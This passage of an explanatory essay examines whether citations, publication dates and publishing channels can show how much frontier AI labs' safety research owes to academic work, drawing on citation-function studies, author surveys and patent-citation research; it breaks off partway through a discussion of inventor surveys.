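# Citations and publication dates as evidence of what frontier AI labs' safety research owes to academic work

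## Intellectual debt and the records that bear on it

Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models, publish research on making those models safe. Universities, independent researchers and non-profits work on the same problems, often with the same tools, and sometimes get similar results. In those cases, whether the lab built on the outside work matters for scientific credit and for deciding which outside research deserves funding. Most readers can judge this only from the lab paper's reference list and the two papers' publication dates.

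An invented but ordinary case shows the difficulty. A university group posts a preprint, which is a paper that its authors release before peer review, on a way of catching false answers by inspecting a language model's internal activity. Six weeks later a lab publishes much the same method, run on a larger model. The lab cites the preprint once, in a sentence that lists five related papers. Some readers conclude that the lab took the method and gave as little credit as it could. Others reply that nobody runs experiments on that scale in six weeks, so the lab must have started before the preprint appeared. Someone who knows the field remarks that both groups had probably read the same paper from the year before. All of them are looking at the same reference and the same two dates. (The work on sparse autoencoders between 2022 and 2024, a real case, comes up later.)

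Part of the dispute comes from conflating intellectual debt, exposure, counterfactual dependence and priority. Intellectual debt is the use of someone else's idea, method or finding in producing a result, whether or not anyone acknowledges it. Use requires exposure, which is contact with the outside work through reading, a talk, a conversation or a hire before the lab made the relevant research decision. Exposure does not imply use, since researchers read far more than they use. Counterfactual dependence means that without the outside work, the lab would not have produced its result, or would have produced it later or in a weaker form. Priority concerns only who reached or published a result first, so a university group can have clear priority over a lab that has never heard of it.

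*Measuring academic influence* (Zhu, Turney and colleagues, 2015) counts a reference as influential only if something central to the citing paper's contribution, such as its main idea, method or problem, came from that reference. This standard is meant to exclude remote debts, such as the one an evolutionary biologist's paper very likely owes to Darwin. The researchers identified influential references by asking each citing paper's authors, and they acknowledged that authors can be wrong in both directions. An author may feel obliged to call a famous paper influential, or may leave out an influential one because they absorbed its idea without noticing or prefer not to admit the debt.

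*Status drives how we cite* (2020), a study of citing behaviour among thousands of authors, describes a "citing pipeline" in which authors must first become aware of a paper, then read it early and carefully enough to adjust their own work, and finally acknowledge the debt by citing it. Authors can skip the middle step, so a citation alone doesn't show an outside reader that the paper influenced the work. In the invented case, the one-line reference proves that somebody at the lab knew of the preprint by the time that version of the lab's paper came out, but not that anybody knew of it when the lab chose its method.

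*Citation Statistics*, a report for the International Mathematical Union (Adler, Ewing and Taylor, 2009), distinguishes two kinds of citation, following Cozzens, who wrote on the meaning of citations in the late 1980s. "Reward" citations acknowledge an intellectual debt, while "rhetorical" citations carry on a scientific conversation, for instance by pointing the reader to a paper that explains some result. One citation can do both. The report uses this distinction to answer Thomson Scientific, the company that ran the best-known citation index, which had written that "Citations are an acknowledgement of intellectual debt." Cozzens held that most citations are rhetorical. Adler and colleagues agree, but they offer little evidence for "most" beyond the experience of practising mathematicians and the fact that nearly 30% of the citations in one mathematics database go to books.

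The distinction readers most often miss is between debt and counterfactual dependence. Suppose a lab team reads a university preprint in March, adopts its method and publishes in June. The team was already working through a list of candidate methods, and without the preprint it would have found this one in May and published in August. The team had exposure to the preprint and used its method, so the debt is real, and a passing mention among related work would understate it. The counterfactual dependence is small, because the preprint only brought the paper forward by two months. The university group has priority either way.

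Philosophers of causation call cases of this kind preemption, where one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. In 1973 David Lewis proposed a theory of causation based on what would have happened had the cause been absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* recounts that doubts about how the theory handled preemption later led him to revise it fairly radically. Whichever theory of causation is right, preemption gives us reason to be wary of the defence "we would have got there anyway", which may be true without reducing the debt.

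A lab's paper can also depend on outside work without owing it an intellectual debt. Suppose a lab hears that a university group is about to publish, and rushes to release its own result a month early. The group's work affected the timing of the lab's paper, but the lab took no idea, method or finding from it.

Which of the two matters depends on who is asking. Someone assigning credit only needs to know that the lab used the work. A funder needs to know whether the lab would have done the research anyway. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) catalogues what the labs publish with funders in mind, since money may be wasted on research that the companies would do without it. In the example above, a grant to the university group saved the lab two months, and gave everyone else whatever the preprint was worth to them, however large the lab's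 intellectual debt.

### Four explanations for a resemblance

When a lab's result resembles earlier or simultaneous outside work, four explanations are in play:

- Use: the lab met the outside work in time and drew on it.
- Parallel work: the two groups reached similar results without either using the other's.
- Common source: an earlier work prompted both groups and explains why their results are alike.
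- Late discovery: the lab learned of the outside work when its own research was essentially done, and all that was left to do was add a reference.

Strictly speaking, common source and late discovery are varieties of parallel work, since in both of them the lab used nothing from the university paper. They have names of their own because they tend to leave different traces. Two groups with a common source will often both cite it. A lab that discovered the preprint late may cite it in the related-work section and nowhere else, or add the reference in a revision. A lab that never noticed the preprint cannot cite it at all. (In what follows, parallel work without further qualification means that neither of the special cases applies.)

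Real cases can also mix independent and borrowed work. A lab may begin a project on its own, read the preprint halfway through, and borrow one trick from it. The lab then owes a debt only for the trick. Arguments about whether a lab "took" a result often go wrong because the two sides have different parts of the paper in mind.

### Weighing one explanation against another

A reference or a date rarely excludes an explanation outright. It makes one explanation more or less probable relative to another, and there is a standard rule for how much:

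posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds between two explanations before considering the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is under one explanation as under the other. The posterior odds are the odds a reader should assign after considering the evidence.

A one-line citation can be very weak evidence that a lab used a preprint rather than discovering it late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labs that used a preprint cite it 90% of the time, and that labs that discovered it late cite it 80% of the time, with the rest lacking the time or inclination to change the manuscript. The likelihood ratio of a citation is then 0.90 / 0.80, or 1.125, which would move a reader who began at even odds from a 50% probability of use to about 53%.

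The citation does show that the lab had noticed the preprint, though, since it couldn't have cited it otherwise. The same citation can be decisive between one pair of explanations and nearly worthless between another, so it makes little sense to call it strong or weak evidence without naming the pair.

The arithmetic also explains much of the disagreement in the opening example. Suppose one reader thinks that labs borrow freely and starts at odds of 3 to 1 for use, while another starts at 1 to 4. After the citation, the first goes from 75% to about 77% and the second from 20% to about 22%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and they disagree as much as before. Only evidence that is much more probable under one explanation than the other can bring their estimates close together. Suppose the lab had instead written in its methods section that it follows the preprint's procedure,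 and that such a sentence is twenty times as likely under use as under late discovery (again an invented figure). The first reader would then go from 75% to about 98% and the second from 20% to about 83%.

A reader may multiply likelihood ratios from several records only if the records are independent given each explanation. If a lab mentions the preprint in its paper and again in the blog post announcing the paper, the two mentions count as one piece of evidence, since whoever wrote the post probably copied the sentence.

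### Where labs publish, and what each channel records

How much a reference or a date can prove depends partly on where the lab published. Safety research usually appears first on arXiv, a public preprint server. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, acknowledges that restricting a review in this way may miss important contributions, because AI safety research often appears first on such servers. According to its help page *Submission Version Availability*, arXiv stamps each submission with the time the submitter sends it in, and keeps earlier versions public after a revision, partly so that people can verify "intellectual priority". Readers can therefore compare the reference lists of successive versions, although the date of a first version is limited evidence of when the work was done.

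Many papers go on to a conference, where reviewers look at the references. NeurIPS and ICLR, two big machine-learning conferences, differ in how they treat recent work. For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS (2026) generally counts preprints and published papers alike as contemporaneous if they appeared online after 1 March, so reviewers will not reject a submission for comparing badly with them. It still expects authors to cite and discuss such papers. Any paper that influenced the submission counts as prior work, and the authors must cite it. A submission very similar to a contemporaneous paper gets additional scrutiny for plagiarism and missing credit.

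ICLR's guide for 2026 reviewers sets a two-month window and counts only peer-reviewed publication. Authors need not compare their work with papers that exist only on arXiv. The guide "strongly encourages" them to cite related preprints they know of, but reviewers may not reject a paper for lacking such a comparison. So a lab that leaves out a recent preprint departs from what NeurIPS expects, whereas ICLR only encourages the citation. Neither rule applies to a paper that a lab posts only on its own website.

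Peer review can also add references to a paper. ICLR allows reviewers to point authors to related work they have missed, and an author who then adds a citation has learned of that work only after submitting the paper. Readers can sometimes see this happen, because NeurIPS publishes the reviews and the discussion with the authors for every accepted paper, and for rejected papers only if the authors agree.

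The labs' own research pages are less formal. Anthropic uses its *Alignment Science Blog* to release research notes and early findings that its team does not think warrant full publication, alongside entries for full papers, and the index sorts them by month without giving the day. OpenAI introduced a similar blog with a post called *Hello World*, which describes the blog as a "lab notebook" for ideas too early, too narrow or too fast-moving for a paper, including work OpenAI would not otherwise have published. Google DeepMind researchers mostly put informal work directly on the forum LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical discussion, according to a comment by one of them under the LessWrong post *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*.

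These posts can show that a lab had an idea months before its formal paper, so they are useful for reconstructing a sequence of events, but they are also easier to alter. In the same comment thread, a reader objected to the wording of OpenAI's opening post, and OpenAI's side replied that it had updated the post. That edit was harmless and openly announced. On arXiv, authors cannot change a public paper without creating a new version, as the help page *To replace an article* explains, so the earlier text stays available for comparison.

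Labs also publish safety results in system cards, the reports they release with a new model to describe its tests and risks. A system card's date therefore depends on the launch schedule, and the research in it may be much older.

Automated citation counts can miss much of the labs' research because it falls outside the databases. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used OpenAlex, an open repository of papers and citations, to compare company and university research up to March 2025. They found that OpenAlex omits papers published on company websites and held no Anthropic papers, so it could not then have been used on its own to study what Anthropic cites. They collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' own sites instead, leaving out system cards. Delaney and colleagues searched arXiv and, by hand, the company websites,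 and found 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Their count still excludes research that the labs never released or released in a form other than a paper.

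## What a citation shows when it is there

A reference list mixes works that a lab's researchers built on with works they merely mention. The entries look alike, so a reader has to work out each one's purpose from the text. The table gives six common purposes, with invented examples from a paper on detecting false answers.

| Job of the reference | Example | Debt to the cited work |
|---|---|---|
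| Source of a method | "We train our detector with X's procedure." | Yes, for the method |
| Baseline | "Our detector beats X's on four of five tests." | Some, for the comparison |
| Support for a claim | "Larger models give more convincing false answers (X)." | Only if the finding shaped the research |
| Background | "Several groups have studied false answers (X, Y, Z)." | Rarely any |
| Courtesy | A mention of X because X is eminent, or a friend | None |
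| Defence against reviewers | "X study a related problem in smaller models." | None |

A citation implies a substantial debt by itself only when it credits the source of a method. Citations of baselines, the existing methods that researchers run to show that theirs does better, are the hardest to judge. Teams often choose a baseline because its weaknesses gave them the idea for the project. They then owe the earlier paper their research question as well as a point of comparison, but the sentence reporting the comparison would read the same if the idea had come from elsewhere.

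A sentence with a supporting reference also reads the same whether the lab's researchers drew on the cited work or found it afterwards. The lab used a university group's finding about large models if that finding led it to study them, but not if its researchers wrote the sentence first and then searched for something to cite.

Courtesy and defensive references usually look like background citations, since researchers don't say that they are citing a paper to please its author. Labs also cite some papers as "concurrent work", which amounts to claiming independence and is discussed later. One reference can serve several of these purposes, so a preprint listed among background papers may also be the source of the method.

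### Sorting references from the outside

Researchers have long labelled citations in papers to find out how common each function of a citation is. Zhu and colleagues review several of these studies. Moravcsik and Murugesan (1975) examined hundreds of references in high-energy physics and judged a third of them redundant and 40% perfunctory. Teufel and colleagues (2006) could assign no specific function to 62.7% of the references they examined, but found that 18.9% supplied something essential, such as a definition, a tool or a starting point.

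These labellers had only the text to go on. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) point out in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* that labellers will take a citation for a rhetorical one if the paper does not make the cited work's influence plain, so the method risks overstating how much citing is rhetorical. An outsider looking for intellectual debts in a lab's paper also has only the text, and is likely to miss some for the same reason.

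A citation doesn't prove that anybody read the cited work. Zhu and colleagues mention an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that authors read only 20% of what they cite. Simkin and Roychowdhury inferred this from distinctive misprints, such as a wrong page number, that authors copied from one reference list to another. The true share is probably higher, because an author can read a paper and still copy its reference from somebody else's list. But some authors clearly do cite work they haven't read. More than 300 papers cite an article by the computer scientist Gerard Salton that doesn't exist. Somebody had merged the references of two real articles. The one-line citation in the invented case therefore doesn't show that anyone at the lab had read the preprint.

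### What authors say about their own references

The people who include a reference are best placed to know what role it played. Teplitskiy and colleagues asked them in what they believe is the largest survey of its kind. Their article is the journal version of *Status drives how we cite*, the 2020 preprint that described the "citing pipeline". The detailed figures below come from the preprint.

The researchers picked 15 academic fields and drew articles published in 2000, 2005 and 2010, taking equal numbers from every level of the citation ranking. They then found papers from 2015 that cited these articles, emailed 63,049 of the corresponding authors, and asked each about two references. About 15% finished the survey. 9,380 authors rated 17,154 references by how much each had influenced the research choices in their paper. A rating of 1 meant a very minor influence; 3 meant the reference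 affected an important part of the paper, such as an additional analysis; 4 meant it influenced a core part, such as the choice of theory or method; and 5 meant it motivated the entire project.

After the researchers excluded self-citations and respondents who took part in a side experiment, 53.6% of references had at most minor influence (a score of 1 or 2). The typical reference in that group led the authors to add a sentence or two to their discussion, or made hardly any difference. The other 46.4% had at least moderate influence.

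The researchers sampled evenly across the citation ranking, so obscure papers, which had less influence, make up more of their data than of an ordinary reference list. The share of minor references in a typical list may therefore be somewhat below 53.6%. The scale also mixes how much an author took from a reference with how much the paper would have changed without it. In the survey, a score of 1 meant that the "paper would've been very similar without this reference", so an author who took a method from one paper but could easily have found it in another might reasonably answer either 1 or 4.

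The researchers also wanted to know whether famous papers attract emptier citations. There were reasons to expect so. A famous name can lend authority to an argument, and Susan Leigh Star complained that authors who cited her classic paper on "boundary objects" tended to miss key features of the concept. On average, though, the survey showed the opposite. The estimated probability that a reference had major influence, meaning a score of 4 or 5, rose with the number of citations that the referenced paper had accumulated:

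| Citations to the referenced paper | Probability of major influence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 15.6% |
| 10,000 | 20.6% |

These estimates come from a statistical model that compares the two references each author rated, so they do not simply reflect some authors rating more generously than others. The journal article summarises the pattern more loosely, saying that citations to the most highly cited papers were two to three times as likely to indicate substantial influence.

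Part of the explanation is when authors find a paper. They found 58.2% of the references before the project began or in its early period, which included design and data collection. They found the other 42% or so in the middle of the project, while drafting the manuscript or during peer review. References found during drafting scored about one point lower for influence, on the five-point scale, than references found before the project. Authors tended to discover famous papers early, often through colleagues or talks, and obscure ones late, often through a database search.

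The side experiment tested whether a paper's fame changes how people see it. Respondents rated papers they had cited, and about 15% of them saw the paper's citation count and rank first. For papers in the bottom half of the ranking, seeing the count lowered ratings of overall quality, significance, generalisability and novelty. It had no substantial effect on ratings for the top half.

This result also casts some doubt on the table above. If a low citation count makes authors think a paper is worse, it may also make them remember it as less influential than it was. Some of the gap between 6.2% and 20.6% could then come from what authors recall or admit.

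### A little-known safety paper in a lab's reference list

Suppose that a lab cites a safety preprint from a small university group, and that hardly anyone else has cited it. Without other information, 6.2% is a reasonable starting estimate of the probability that the preprint had a major influence on the lab's paper. That is too low to conclude from the citation alone that the paper owes much to the preprint, but several details of the case should change the estimate.

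The preprint's citation count is low partly because the preprint is new. The papers in the survey were mostly five to fifteen years old, so if one had a single citation, almost everybody had passed over it for years. A six-week-old preprint has had no time to collect citations and could already be the most discussed paper in its subfield. Its count is very little evidence of whether the lab's researchers heard of it early, and the link between fame and influence seems to depend largely on that.

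The 15 fields included electrical engineering and telecommunications but not computer science. Machine-learning researchers post and read preprints quickly, and scanning new papers every morning might make them more likely to see relevant work early. It might just as easily fill their reference lists with papers they skimmed the week before submission. The survey cannot show which effect is larger.

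Disputed cases differ from ordinary references because someone asks about a debt only after noticing that the lab's result resembles the preprint, and that resemblance is itself evidence of influence. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a close resemblance is ten times as likely when the cited paper had a major influence as when it did not. A probability of 6.2%, or odds of about 1 to 15, would then rise to odds of 10 to 15, or 40%. For a paper with 1,000 citations, the same resemblance would raise the probability from 15.6% to about 65%. The university group's obscurity therefore counts against its claim but does not settle the matter.

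The survey calls a reference a "major influence" if it shaped the core of the paper or prompted the whole project. If a lab took one useful trick from the preprint, an honest author might rate that reference at 2 or 3. The 6.2% therefore leaves out most smaller influences, which are probably more common.

The rival explanation is late discovery. Authors found 42% of references after the early stage, which is a rough guide to how often this happens. Finding a paper after making the main decisions is an ordinary part of research, and a lab that says it came across the preprint while writing up is describing something that happens to most authors. We can't tell from the citation alone whether it happened in this case.

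### Signs of influence in the text

Outsiders can rarely survey a lab's authors, so Zhu and colleagues asked whether a computer could identify a paper's influential references from the paper itself. They used a blog post to recruit forty researchers, thirty of them computer scientists, who contributed 100 of their own papers and named the essential references in each. The researchers named 322 of the 3,143 references (10.3%), or about three per paper.

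That is far below the 46.4% of references with at least moderate influence in the author survey, and much of the difference probably comes from the wording of the question. The researchers had just read on the form that most papers rest on one to four essential references, so they were unlikely to name ten. They were also asked for "those without which the work would not have been possible", so a researcher who had borrowed a method but could have managed with another might leave out the paper it came from.

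Zhu and colleagues then tested 38 features of the references and the text around them. These included where in the paper a citation appears, whether the authors name the cited researchers in the sentence, how closely the title of the cited work matches the citing paper's vocabulary, and whether nearby words express emotion. They scored each attempt with the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of the references picked out that really were influential) with recall (the share of influential references that the method picked out):

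F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best single predictor was the number of times the paper mentions the reference. It scored 0.35, compared with 0.12 for the cited work's total number of citations and 0.10 for random guessing. The low score for citation totals is consistent with the author survey, in which fame raised the probability of major influence from 6% to 20%. That difference is clear across thousands of references but doesn't help much in picking out the three that matter in one paper. The best combination that Zhu and colleagues found scored 0.42. It used four features: the number of mentions, the similarity between the cited work's title and the core of the paper, the number of sections in which the reference appears, and whether it is a self-citation.

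These scores are modest. The program guessed three influential references in each paper, so when it used only mentions, it was in effect choosing the three mentioned most often. About 36% of its guesses were right, and it found 41% of the references that the authors had named. By rough arithmetic on these averages, being among the three most-mentioned references has a likelihood ratio of about 5, which raises the probability of influence from 10% to 36%. For a reference outside the top three, the probability falls only from 10% to about 7%. Frequent mention is therefore fair evidence of influence, but a single passing mention does little to rule it out.

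Even frequent mention is less informative in the cases people argue about. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work by Hou, Li and Niu, who found that authors mention closely related papers (those sharing at least ten references with the citing paper) an average of 3.35 times, against 1.88 for other papers. A lab whose result resembles a university preprint has good reason to mention the preprint repeatedly, to compare numbers and explain what differs, even if nobody at the lab saw it until the experiments were over. The likelihood ratio of 5 comes from all kinds of references together, and it is probably smaller for two similar papers.

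Other cues that readers notice were less useful for judging influence. Zhu and colleagues tested whether a citation stands alone or in a group, and whether it comes first in the group, and neither helped much. This matters in the invented case, where a critic might well say the lab buried the preprint by citing it in a sentence listing five related papers. Emotional language didn't help much either. The date helped a little. References from the same year as the citing paper had a weak or negative correlation with influence, while those from the year before had a positive one. This suggests a little extra caution about debts to very recent work, though the correlations are small and the papers came from only forty volunteers.

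They thought a citation in the methods section might be a good sign, but they did not test that cue. An explicit statement that the lab follows the preprint's procedure is much better evidence than any of these cues, but most citations come without one.

All of this depends on the authors' labels, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that authors may misjudge influence or hide it. A program trained on such labels learns how people cite the works they are willing to call influential. It has no examples of hidden influence to learn from, so if a lab hides its debt to a source by citing the source once, in passing, the program will most likely classify the reference as unimportant.

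### Counts over many papers

These uncertainties would average out over thousands of papers if the groups being compared cited for the same mix of reasons, but nobody has shown that they do. We therefore can't assume that the total number of references from labs to universities shows what the labs owe.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues (2025) made the largest recent count, covering about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and about 1.8 million references in them. They divided the papers into those with industry funding, those with public or non-profit funding, and those with none. To measure insularity, they took the share of industry-funded papers' references that go to other industry-funded work and subtracted the average of that share across all three groups.

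The share of references going to industry-funded work was 2 percentage points higher in industry-funded papers than the average across all three groups. Because that average includes the industry-funded papers themselves, their share was 3 points higher than in the other two groups. For example, if 12% of the references in those groups went to industry-funded work, the share in industry-funded papers would be 15%. (These percentages are invented to illustrate the measured gap.) The gap is small in absolute terms but more noticeable in proportion, because industry-funded papers made up only about a tenth of the total.

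Their detailed results show that all three groups of papers favoured their own kind, and that on that measure the industry-funded papers did so least. Their abstract, however, describes industry-funded work as more insular than unfunded work, so a reader who saw only that claim could wrongly conclude that industry is unusual in ignoring outsiders.

The difference in the age of references is even smaller. In papers from 2018 to 2022, the average reference was 4.79 years old for industry-funded work, 4.92 for work with public or non-profit funding, and just over 5 for unfunded work. The gap between the first two is about seven weeks. With so many papers, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come from the choice of topics, since a paper on large language models has few old papers to cite, whatever its funding.

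The study also fits the question about frontier labs badly:

- The data end in 2022, before most of the labs' current safety research.
- NeurIPS is missing because the researchers could not match it in Scopus, the database they used. Papers that labs post only on their own websites are outside the ten conferences altogether.
- "Industry" means that a company appears in a paper's funding statement. A university paper with a Google grant therefore counts as industry-funded, while a paper that a lab's employees wrote on salary may count as unfunded if they had no grant to acknowledge.

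The last of these is the most serious. Some of the "industry" work that industry-funded papers cite so often may come from universities, and some of the labs' own papers may be in the unfunded group. Even with better labels, insularity would be an ambiguous sign, because people whose funders have similar interests work on similar problems and would still cite one another more often if everybody cited perfectly.

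In *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) studied research from 2000 to 2022 on natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text. They counted citations between universities and companies, compared the methods, tools and datasets named in each side's papers, and measured how similar the texts were. The two sides grew more alike, particularly after changes in technology, when academia became less dominant as a source of knowledge and the exchange became more even.

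Their reading of the citations rests on treating each one as a flow of knowledge from the cited side to the citing side. The author survey gives reason to doubt that for about half of all references. The growing similarity doesn't repair the problem, because universities and companies that both adopt a new kind of model will start naming the same tools whether or not they learn from each other. In the terms used earlier, it could be a common source at the scale of a whole field. (Counts of the citations in patents, which researchers also use to trace what firms take from science, have their own difficulties, discussed in the next section.)

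### Citations that labs receive

A study by Strauss and colleagues is closer to the subject. It covers 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from between January 2020 and March 2025, 383 from five companies and 795 from six American universities. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities. These counts do not by themselves establish that academic safety research now owes more to the labs than the labs owe to it.

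Citation totals cannot show how much a lab owes to academic work, because they count only the citations that its papers received. That debt would show up, if anywhere, in the references that the lab's own papers make. Two lab papers could have 1,000 citations each even if one adapted a method from a university preprint and the other was developed from scratch. A highly cited paper may also owe a great deal to earlier work, since a lab that takes a little-known idea, runs it on a famous model and publicises the result may collect most of the citations that the idea will ever get.

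Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that their citation figures do not account for originality, and that in many areas academics establish the fundamental concepts which companies then apply and refine. They give neural networks, reinforcement learning and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as examples. The transformer is an odd choice, since Zhao and colleagues credit it to industry, and the 2017 paper that introduced it came mainly from Google researchers. Well-informed people can evidently disagree about the origin of even a very famous idea, and reference lists will not settle the origins of obscure ones.

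They also say that they did not explore how company and university research interact. They found surprisingly few papers with authors from both sides, but observed that academic experts constantly move to company labs and back. A researcher who joins a lab from a university brings years of reading, seminars and half-finished ideas, and only a fraction of this will ever appear as references.

### The missing count

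The most relevant count would compare the share of references to academic work in the labs' safety papers with the share in university papers on the same topics. No such count from 2025 or 2026 appears to exist.

Labelling references as industry or outside work would not be hard. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts an asterisk beside every "industry-affiliated" reference, meaning one that a for-profit AI company published or that has more than half its authors at such a company. Somebody could apply the same rule to the reference lists of the labs' safety papers, including those on company websites. The rule would need some adjusting, since it does not separate universities from non-profits or independent researchers, and a paper by three university researchers and two lab employees would count as outside work unless the company had published it.

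The comparison with university papers matters as much as the labels. If 60% of a lab's references went to academic work, that might seem generous, but less so if the figure for university papers on the same topics were 80%. The lower figure could still come from the labs' choice of problems or from greater familiarity with their own colleagues' work. If the rates in the author survey held for these papers, a little under half of the academic references would have had at least moderate influence on the research, and the count would not show which ones.

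## How firms' citations compare with what their researchers say they used

Teplitskiy and colleagues asked authors about references already in their papers, so their results could not include work that authors had used but not cited. Finding such work requires asking researchers what outside work they used, without starting from the reference list, and then comparing their answers with what they cited. Roach and Cohen (2012) did this for industrial firms in *Lens or Prism?*. They tested patent references, which economists have long used to trace how university research reaches companies.

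They distinguished two ways citations can mislead. An error of omission occurs when citations fail to record a real flow of knowledge, as when a company takes a method from a consultant's unpublished notes and cites nothing. An error of commission occurs when a citation reflects something other than a flow of knowledge, as when a company's lawyers add a reference because they fear a lawsuit.

### 676 R&D units and their patents

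The independent measure came from the Carnegie Mellon Survey, a 1994 survey of managers of industrial R&D labs. The managers reported what fraction of their unit's projects over the previous three years had used public research, meaning research from universities, government labs and similar institutions. They chose one of five bands, from less than 10% to more than 90%.

Roach and Cohen matched the answers to patents that the same units had applied for between 1991 and 1993. Large companies often have several research sites, so they assigned a patent to a site only if the company's name matched and at least one inventor lived within 35 miles of it. This gave them 676 units with an average of 10.9 patents each. They counted references to public institutions' patents separately from references to publications by those institutions' researchers, such as journal articles and conference papers.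 Publications made up almost 80% of the references to public research.

The managers' answers are also imperfect. The survey's bands are coarse, and they measure how many projects used public research, not how heavily each project used it. Managers may also have forgotten things or given the answer that sounded best. Roach and Cohen need only assume that the survey and the citations go wrong for different reasons, and they don't claim that the survey is more accurate. The assumption is plausible because the lawyers and patent examiners who add references to a patent don't influence managers' survey answers.

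Their sample also makes citations look like a more complete record than they are. The researchers left out nearly a quarter of the surveyed units that reported using public research. Those units had no patents, so citations would have recorded nothing for them.

Firms' reported use of public research closely matched their citations only when averaged by industry. Across industries, average reported use had a correlation of 0.87 with the share of patents citing public research. Across individual firms, reported use had correlations of 0.14 to 0.23 with the various citation measures, and 0.12 to 0.16 after controlling for industry. Citations showed that biotechnology draws heavily on public research, but they were a poor guide to which of two biotechnology firms drew on it more.

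### Why the errors don't average out

A weak correlation could simply mean that citations are noisy, in which case collecting more of them would help. Roach and Cohen argue that the problem is worse than that, using a model with two equations:

k = β1X1 + β2X2

kc = α1X1 + γP + v

Here k is the true flow of knowledge into a firm, and kc is the flow as citations measure it. X1 is the kinds of flow that citations reflect, such as reading published papers, and X2 is the kinds they miss, such as a consultant's advice. P is anything that changes the number of citations without any knowledge flowing, such as a policy of citing heavily to protect patents in court. The Greek letters are weights, and v is random noise.

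If we assume for simplicity that α1 equals β1, subtracting the first equation from the second gives the error:

kc − k = γP − β2X2 + v

For the error to be mere noise, it would have to average zero and be unrelated to the true flow. It will average zero only if the extra citations happen to cancel the missing ones. It is also related to the true flow, because X2 appears in both, with a minus sign in the error. If X1 and X2 are unrelated to each other, and P and v are unrelated to the true flow, then:

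Cov(kc − k, k) = −β2² Var(X2)

This is negative whenever private channels matter and firms differ in how much they use them. Citations therefore tend to understate the flow most for firms that take in the most knowledge. The understatement is larger if firms that read widely also hire more consultants.

In an invented example with every weight set to 1, firm A takes 6 units of knowledge from papers and 2 from consultants, while firm B takes 4 from papers and 8 from consultants. The true totals are 8 for A and 12 for B, but citations reflect only the knowledge from papers, so they wrongly rank A above B, by 6 to 4. Another ten years of patents from the same two firms would make this wrong ranking look more reliable. If A's lawyers also add 3 units of protective references, A's citations rise to 9 and the gap grows from 2 to 5.

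To identify what belongs in X2 and P, the researchers used the same factors to predict both the managers' answers and the number of citations. A factor that predicts only the answers is a likely source of omissions, while one that predicts only the citations is a likely source of commissions.

### What the citations caught and missed

The table gives the main results for references to publications. Each percentage is the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the factor, except in the row on new projects, which compares units that answered yes with those that answered no.

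| Factor | Managers' reported use of public research | References to publications |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on publications, conferences and informal contact | +183% | +17% |
| Reliance on consulting, contract research and joint projects | Higher | No clear link |
| Public research suggested new projects | Higher | +20.9% |
| Public research helped complete existing projects | Higher | No clear link |
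| Spending on basic research | Higher | No clear link |
| Share of R&D staff with a PhD or MD | +16.9% | +39.4% |
| General habit of citing heavily | No clear link | +70.5% |
| Belief that patents protect inventions well | No clear link | +12.4% |
| Reliance on secrecy | No clear link | −12.2% |

The two columns are on different scales. Roach and Cohen describe the 183% as a rise in the share of projects using public research, but it comes from a model of the odds that a manager chose a higher band, so it is probably a change in those odds. The gap between 183% and 17% therefore doesn't measure how much the citations leave out.

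The rows where only one column shows a link are more informative. Consulting is the most troubling omission, because earlier work with the same survey found that it was one of the main ways public research reaches industry. Citations probably miss help with existing projects because a patent describes what is new about a product and may not mention the methods used to develop it. Basic research rarely produces anything a firm can patent, so there is often no document in which a citation could appear.

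The general habit of citing has by far the largest effect on errors of commission, where a firm cites research it didn't use. Units with more PhDs also cited more public research, even after Roach and Cohen controlled for how much the managers said they used. Roach and Cohen think the likeliest reason is that academic training teaches people to cite generously, but they acknowledge that PhDs may instead be citing research their units did use and the managers didn't report.

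References to patents matched managers' reports less closely than references to publications did. They had no clear link with reliance on publications and conferences, or with public research as a source of new projects. With other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in managers' reported use went with 20.7% more references to publications but only 8.1% more references to patents. Patent examiners add many of the references to other patents, but removing their additions did not improve the results in a test using 2001 patents from 351 of the units.

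Roach and Cohen then estimated how much the omissions would distort a study of public research's effect on firms. They took the part of the managers' answers that citations could not predict and used it, alongside the citations, to predict each unit's innovative performance. They measured performance by the number of patents a unit held, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. The two predictors had roughly equal effects, so a study relying on citations alone might underestimate the influence of public research "perhaps by half". That figure refers to the effect on a firm's patents, not to the share of the research it used that went uncited. Roach and Cohen call the exercise illustrative and note that it may favour citations, because citations also enter the measure of performance.

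### Asking the inventors

Managers may not know where every idea in their unit came from. Corsino, Mariani and Torrisi, in *Firm Strategic Behavior and the Measurement of Knowledge Flows with Patent Citations*, used inventors' answers about 12,619 research projects that led to European patent applications between 2003 and 2005. To measure knowledge that came from other firms, they added up each inventor's ratings, from 0 to 5, of the importance of customers, users, suppliers, competitors and consulting firms.

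The correlation between these totals and the number of references to other firms' patents was almost zero. This is partly because the survey asked about useful knowledge from people who may hold no patent to cite, such as a customer who explains what is wrong with a product. When the researchers separated the sources, knowledge from competitors was associated with slightly more references and knowledge from users with slightly fewer.

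They then repeated Roach and Cohen's comparison, counting only the references that the applicants had added themselves:

- Projects with a formal collaboration scored 2.2 points higher for outside knowledge, against an average of 9.6, yet their patents had about 0.2 fewer references, against an average of 2.
- Reliance on technical conferences went with higher scores and no detectable change in references.
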